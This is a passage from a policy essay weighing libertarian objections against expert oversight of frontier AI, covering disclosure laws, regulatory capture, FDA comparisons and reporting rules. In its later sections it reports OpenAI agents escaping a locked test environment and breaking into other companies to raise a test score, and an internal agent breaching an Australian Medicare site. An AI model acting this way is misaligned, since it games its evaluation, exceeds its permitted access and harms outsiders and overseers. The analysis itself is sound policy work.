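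The same fine would be ruinous for the companies that Gibson funds. 1517 Fund's first investments range from $50,000 to $1 million and average $400,000, so a $1 million fine could take everything a founder had just raised from it. But none of these young companies is anywhere near $500 million in revenue, and high revenue alone would not bring them under the law. Figma, a Thiel Fellow's company, took in about $750 million in 2024, but it makes design software rather than frontier models.

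The RAISE Act applies to at least one company with a former Thiel Fellow among its founders. Strachman told The Sure Shot Entrepreneur that Chris Olah came into the programme interested in 3D printing, moved early into AI research and co-founded Anthropic. He is a good example of Gibson's claim that people can reach the frontier without the usual credentials. The act requires Anthropic to describe how it manages the risks of its models, whatever credentials the people who built them have, so Gibson's case against diplomas gives no reason to oppose it.

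Small companies could still pay indirectly through higher prices for the frontier models they build on. The increase should be tiny, because the fixed costs are spread over at least $500 million of revenue.

The threshold has a different weakness because revenue measures what a company can pay, not how dangerous its models are. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train a very capable model and still fall under New York's revenue threshold, even though legislators meant to spare poor start-ups.

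Gibson's criticism of the Paper Belt applies much less to disclosure rules than to approval rules, because the developer writes the document itself and no official has to declare it sound before work can continue. The document proves only that the company has made a public promise, which others can hold it to later.

Gibson knows that a company's claims about its own product can be misleading. He complained on The Investor's Podcast that makers of car sensors announce impressive ranges without mentioning that they tested the sensors in a white room. On a road at night, the object ahead may reflect only 5% or 10% of the light. AI developers who choose their own safety tests have the same temptation to test under favorable conditions and report only the results.

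Illinois tries to solve this problem with independent auditors, which brings back a certificate. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do for their accounts, the auditors will have a reason to please them. Gibson's favourite banking example is a warning here, because the accounting firm KPMG approved Silicon Valley Bank's accounts two weeks before the bank failed. An audit can confirm that a developer followed its published framework, but following a poor framework would not make a model safe.

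These laws fit Gibson's ideas better as a way to give independent judges evidence. In the GitHub model, which he prefers to degrees, many people vouch for work they have seen, so the code has to be available for them to read. Outsiders can't see inside a frontier developer, so they can judge it only if the company publishes something. Disclosure rules make some of that material public, and researchers, journalists and rival companies can then disagree about it openly. A libertarian could object to the compulsion, but few developers would disclose their worst incidents voluntarily.

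### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who once worked with Thiel at PayPal, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that established companies are asking for rules that will protect them from competitors. It has some force because Amodei runs one of the companies that would be regulated, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed his call in September for a slowdown. When an industry's leading companies agree that everyone should slow down, it's reasonable to ask whether they also want less competition.

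The suspicion predates the plan. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate hearing that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was "a great analogy" for the AI agency he said was needed. Mangu-Ward replied that a handful of companies with billions invested and a long head start would benefit from rules they helped write. Altman has dismissed such worries as intellectually dishonest.

The best reply to Sacks is that capture normally works by raising costs for newcomers, while the main duties in Amodei's plan fall on frontier developers, including his own company. The waiting period of two or three months would delay whichever company was first to have a much stronger model, and its rivals could use that time to catch up. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for that. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to read the plan carefully, but it doesn't make the plan wrong.

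The reply is much more convincing for disclosure than for a power to block. A state that collects incident reports cannot easily use them to keep a new company out of the market. Officials who can stop a training run could keep one out, and they would probably need to hire people from the frontier developers to understand what they were reviewing. Some of those people would expect to go back. Even without corruption, they might find a familiar company's methods reassuring and a newcomer's alarming. A new competitor would face these officials just as it first became a serious threat to the established companies.

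Gibson would probably share some of Sacks's suspicion, judging by what he has said about banks. He complained to Frontlines that until the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, the government had in practice guaranteed all deposits at the largest Wall Street banks but not at smaller ones. Regulators had come to think that letting a big bank fail would be too harmful to the country, though they had not set out to favour the big banks. A government that relied on two or three AI developers for its defence or its economy could easily come to think the same about them.

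## The case for expert oversight of AI, and where the two sides part

People who defend public agencies concede much of Gibson's criticism. The Federation of American Scientists' *Bureaucracy as Social Hope*, which introduces a set of essays mainly about climate policy, admits that environmental reviews adopted for good reasons now delay clean energy. It calls it "deeply odd" that Americans still live largely with the agencies and procedures of the 1970s. But it attributes government's poor performance to lost staff and expertise and a buildup of required analyses, so it argues for rebuilding the agencies.

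### What an agency can find out

The most developed argument for oversight is that it produces information. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), an AI Now Institute report that grew out of a workshop of former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists, credits the FDA with much of what the public knows about medicines. Amy Kapczynski, who advised the project, says we knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A company that wants to sell a drug has to run trials and give the FDA the results. Since 2007 the FDA has also had to publish the analysis behind its approvals.

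The FDA can demand all this because it controls access to the market. Its power drops sharply once a drug is on sale. The AI Now Institute thinks AI regulators have only this weaker, after-sale power, and that big technology companies treat fines as a budget item. Still, the institute does not endorse a new agency for AI. It thinks drug-style approval suits particular applications much better than general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance. It also admits that the FDA's requirements hinder competition and that staff move between the agency and the industry.

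Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should start recruiting experts and setting up secure testing for AI now, and should collect information before they restrict anything. They reject both an FDA-style licence and leaving AI to the market. They think AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do. If that happens, they think some government oversight will be unavoidable, and preparing for it takes years.

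The burden on companies could be very small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

Supporters of expert oversight grant libertarians the example of nuclear power, where they think excessive regulation probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths through air pollution. But they point out that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. They also expect an unprepared government to regulate more harshly when it finally acts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Leviathan Waking* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary America that has a drug industry but no FDA. When a company warns that its new cancer drug is lethal at a slightly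 higher dose, the government still gets involved, but with no agency in place, officials hurriedly invent a voluntary testing scheme, which the company skips.

Winter and Bullock are less convincing about spending. They want governments to spend almost without limit, and argue that a measure is worth its cost if it has a 5% chance of helping. That reasoning would justify nearly any government agency, including the kind of "zombie" that Gibson thinks NASA became.

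### Is delay or error costlier?

Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said in 2026 that the administration was considering requiring advanced AI models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control, opens its reply with beta blockers, which doctors use to treat heart disease and high blood pressure. According to the article, the FDA first approved one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article estimates that this and related delays led to thousands of deaths a year.

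The article cites no study for that figure. Critics of the FDA often quote a version from the pharmacologist William Wardell, 10,000 lives a year, but it concerns a different beta blocker, practolol, which British doctors could prescribe and American doctors could not. Practolol is supposed to show the harm done by delay, but it also did the kind of harm regulators feared. It damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. It may still have saved more people than it hurt, since a large trial found fewer deaths among heart-attack patients who took it.

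The ten-year wait for propranolol also kept fewer patients from the drug than one might expect from the dates. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, American doctors may prescribe it for others, and many did so with propranolol.

Supporters of expert oversight can point to the disasters that led to the approval rules. In 1937 an American company dissolved the drug sulfanilamide in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture for safety, and more than a hundred people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the medicine only because it was labeled an "elixir", which was supposed to contain alcohol, and it contained none. The next year Congress required proof that new drugs were safe. Under that law the FDA later held back thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children, nearly all of them abroad.

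In a 1985 article for the *Cato Journal*, Dale Gieringer estimated that FDA delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade, while the agency's extra caution prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. But he was comparing the United States with other countries that also regulated drugs. His estimates suggest that the FDA was too slow, but they don't show that patients would have been safer without it.

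Better evidence comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had taken at most about 56,000. So delay probably did more harm than mistaken approvals, at least at the speed the FDA had been working. But the FDA got faster by adding staff, and it kept all its powers. The AI Now Institute dislikes the fees because they make the agency answer to the companies it reviews.

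*Out of Control* compares the 10 to 15 years a drug takes from discovery to registration with AI models that "come and go in just 10-15 months". Most of those years are spent on research and trials, not on waiting for officials. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a preliminary draft by Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, similarly argues that the main expense is the experiments that come before the agency's decision. Some of those experiments would be worth doing even if the agency didn't require them, since a doctor needs to know whether a drug works.

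Carpenter takes no position on whether drug approval is worth its cost. He asks what it needs in order to work at all, starting from a definition: the regulator makes a company experiment on a product before selling it, and can then refuse permission on the basis of the results. He finds that this depends on several conditions that AI meets poorly:

- **A definite product.** A molecule stays the same from one patient to the next. Developers can cheaply adapt an AI model into many versions, and it is unclear which of them would need new approval.
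- **Harms that one can count.** Doctors know what liver damage looks like and can record how often a drug causes it. There is no comparable list for AI.
- **Visible development and testing.** It is hard to run a clinical trial or market a drug in secret. A company could train a model without telling anyone, although the computing power it uses might give it away.

Carpenter illustrates the problem of counting harms with a model from insurance. Total harm is the sum of the harm from every accident in a period, so on average it equals the expected number of accidents multiplied by the average harm from each. If a drug damages the liver of one patient in a thousand and 100,000 people take it, regulators can expect about 100 cases, and they know roughly how much each case harms the patient. With an AI model that might help to attack a power grid, they don't know how many attacks to expect or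 how much harm each would do.

Gieringer and Philipson could compare delay with error because trials had shown what the drugs did. Nobody can yet make that comparison for a frontier model, so the drug record doesn't show whether waiting would cause more deaths than it prevented. Carpenter suggests that regulators work through imagined disasters, as armies do in war games, because the worst past accident is a poor guide to the worst possible one. But he warns against choosing the strictest rule just because someone has imagined the end of the world.

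Mistakes with AI can also be harder to undo. A company can withdraw a drug and mostly stop the harm, but nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. The delays now under discussion are much shorter than ten years, and Amodei proposes waiting two or three months.

Researchers could study delays that have already happened. In spring 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model, which could find and exploit hidden flaws in important software. Posner's *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs* describes how the company first gave the model to more than 40 organisations so that they could fix the flaws. Researchers could count how many serious flaws these organisations repaired before the public or a rival company got a similar model, and examine what everyone else lost by waiting. One case would not settle the matter, but several would be much better evidence than the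 beta blocker example.

Carpenter disagrees with Winter and Bullock about what happens if a rule turns out to be a mistake. Carpenter expects AI rules to be easier to reverse than drug rules, because companies and professions have not yet organised themselves around them. Winter and Bullock think regulation tends to stay in place. The FDA's history gives some support to both views. The agency has relaxed some requirements, for example by accepting a shrinking tumour as evidence instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer, but the basic requirement of approval before sale has lasted since 1938. Carpenter suggests starting with registration and reporting, which would at least give regulators information about what they were regulating.

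### Who knows enough to judge?

Gibson thinks prestigious experts hold back newcomers with better ideas. That objection has little force against "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about AI published on July 28, 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), all 1,134 people who had signed by that day worked at companies building frontier models, and Amodei was one of them. A day later, Nolan reported more than 1,200 signatories in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case it becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate pause.

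A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes an OpenAI statement that the world may at some point need to pace the rate of progress.

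The letter is evidence that many people who build AI take the danger seriously, but we can't infer from the number of signatures what share of the builders agree. The companies involved employ well over 100,000 people, most of whom don't work on frontier models. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to join a company that talks about safety. Some executives who signed might benefit from rules that keep out competitors, although most employees would probably lose money if their employers slowed down.

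Knowing how to build a model is also different from knowing how to regulate one. An engineer may understand how a system behaves in tests without knowing how a three-month delay would affect a hospital. Builders can miss things about their own products, as the makers of the sulfanilamide elixir did. Winter and Bullock note that AI systems may have abilities their developers don't know about at first.

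Each company fears that its rivals will overtake it if it slows down alone, but a government can bind all of them at once. The signatories were not asking officials to understand AI better than they themselves do, and officials can enforce a common rule without being the best judges of the technology. This partly answers Mangu-Ward, who doubted that politicians could know more than the divided experts, although somebody still has to decide when to use such a rule.

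Gibson's own practice is a reasonable guide for that decision. When he couldn't judge Austin Russell's lasers, he asked physicists who could. Officials could do the same with AI engineers, but only if those engineers felt free to talk. Winter and Bullock point out that California's new protection for people who report catastrophic risks covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage them. A programmer who noticed something alarming would have to rely on older laws, which protect people who report lawbreaking. A federal bill that Winter and Bullock support would also cover warnings about serious dangers when nobody has broken the law.

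To test who judges best, developers, outside testers and government staff could each write down, before every major release, how they expect the model to behave and what kinds of accident they expect. A year later, they could compare their predictions with events. Gibson would have little reason to object, because the test ignores credentials. If the officials did no better than chance, the case for letting them block a training run would be very weak.

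### Can people opt out?

A student who skips college bears most of the consequences personally, but an unsafe AI agent can harm people who never chose to deal with the company running it.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to parliament.

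| Date | Event | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the Medicare site and takes public and non-public data | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the site | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff at Services Australia see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the security flaw | 88 |
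| September 19 | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). He also complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

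Exit would not have helped here, because an Australian could avoid every OpenAI product and still depend on a government website that an OpenAI agent had entered. Moving to a charter city would help only if the city kept its computers off the internet. Customers can punish OpenAI by leaving, but only after they learn what happened, and for 83 days OpenAI did not tell the Australian government.

It is harder to say what kind of oversight would have prevented the breach or caught it sooner. A rule requiring approval before a model goes on sale would probably not have prevented it, because the agent was not on sale. Outside evaluators working inside OpenAI might have noticed it sooner, but they too would have had to find one incident among what the company described as billions of test and training runs.

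A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI discovered the breach on August 12, a requirement to tell Services Australia within 72 hours would have meant sending the email by August 15, nearly four weeks earlier than it did. The deadline wouldn't have shortened the first 54 days, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. To shorten that period, the law would have to require better monitoring of agents or penalise companies for failing to look.

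The government's own failures were smaller. OpenAI sent its warning to an address for tips from the public, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Nine of the 92 days passed between that email and the news reaching the prime minister's office. More seriously, a flaw in the website let anyone send it commands without a password. If Services Australia had fixed that flaw, the agent's method would have failed, and no AI regulator would have been needed. Pearlman (2026) also reported that the breach had exposed gaps in Australia's cyber defences, in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*.

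The case also gives Gibson's side an argument, because existing public bodies left the site open and did not notice the intrusion, and the government now plans to create another public body. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reported in November that Australia intends to make companies report such breaches and to set up a dedicated regulator. The regulator could penalise companies that fail to report quickly or that refuse independent checks of their models. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the regulator would find qualified staff. Winter and Bullock share this worry, which is a reason to begin hiring before the law takes effect.

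A libertarian could prefer to make companies pay for the damage they cause. This would fit Gibson's outlook better than a licence, because companies would not need anyone's permission. One of the 18 recommendations that the government accepted is similar. It would create a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Such an offence could apply where ordinary hacking law may not, because hacking law usually requires someone to have intended the break-in. OpenAI has said that the incident was unintentional.

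Liability, however, works only if the victim knows about the harm, so it works much better alongside a duty to report. The company must also be able to pay. OpenAI could easily cover the damage from a minor breach of a statistics site, but it might not be able to cover the damage from an attack that shut down a country's hospitals. Carpenter notes that approval rules often operate alongside liability, so choosing one does not rule out the other.

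The Medicare breach therefore makes a strong case for compulsory reporting and a much weaker one for requiring permission in advance. Reporting and liability might be enough if companies started finding break-ins within days and paid for the damage. But if outsiders kept suffering serious harm that no company could repair, there would be a stronger case for stopping some systems before they run. Australia already has some of the evidence needed to judge this. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the country has published only the recommendations of its review, not the findings. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.
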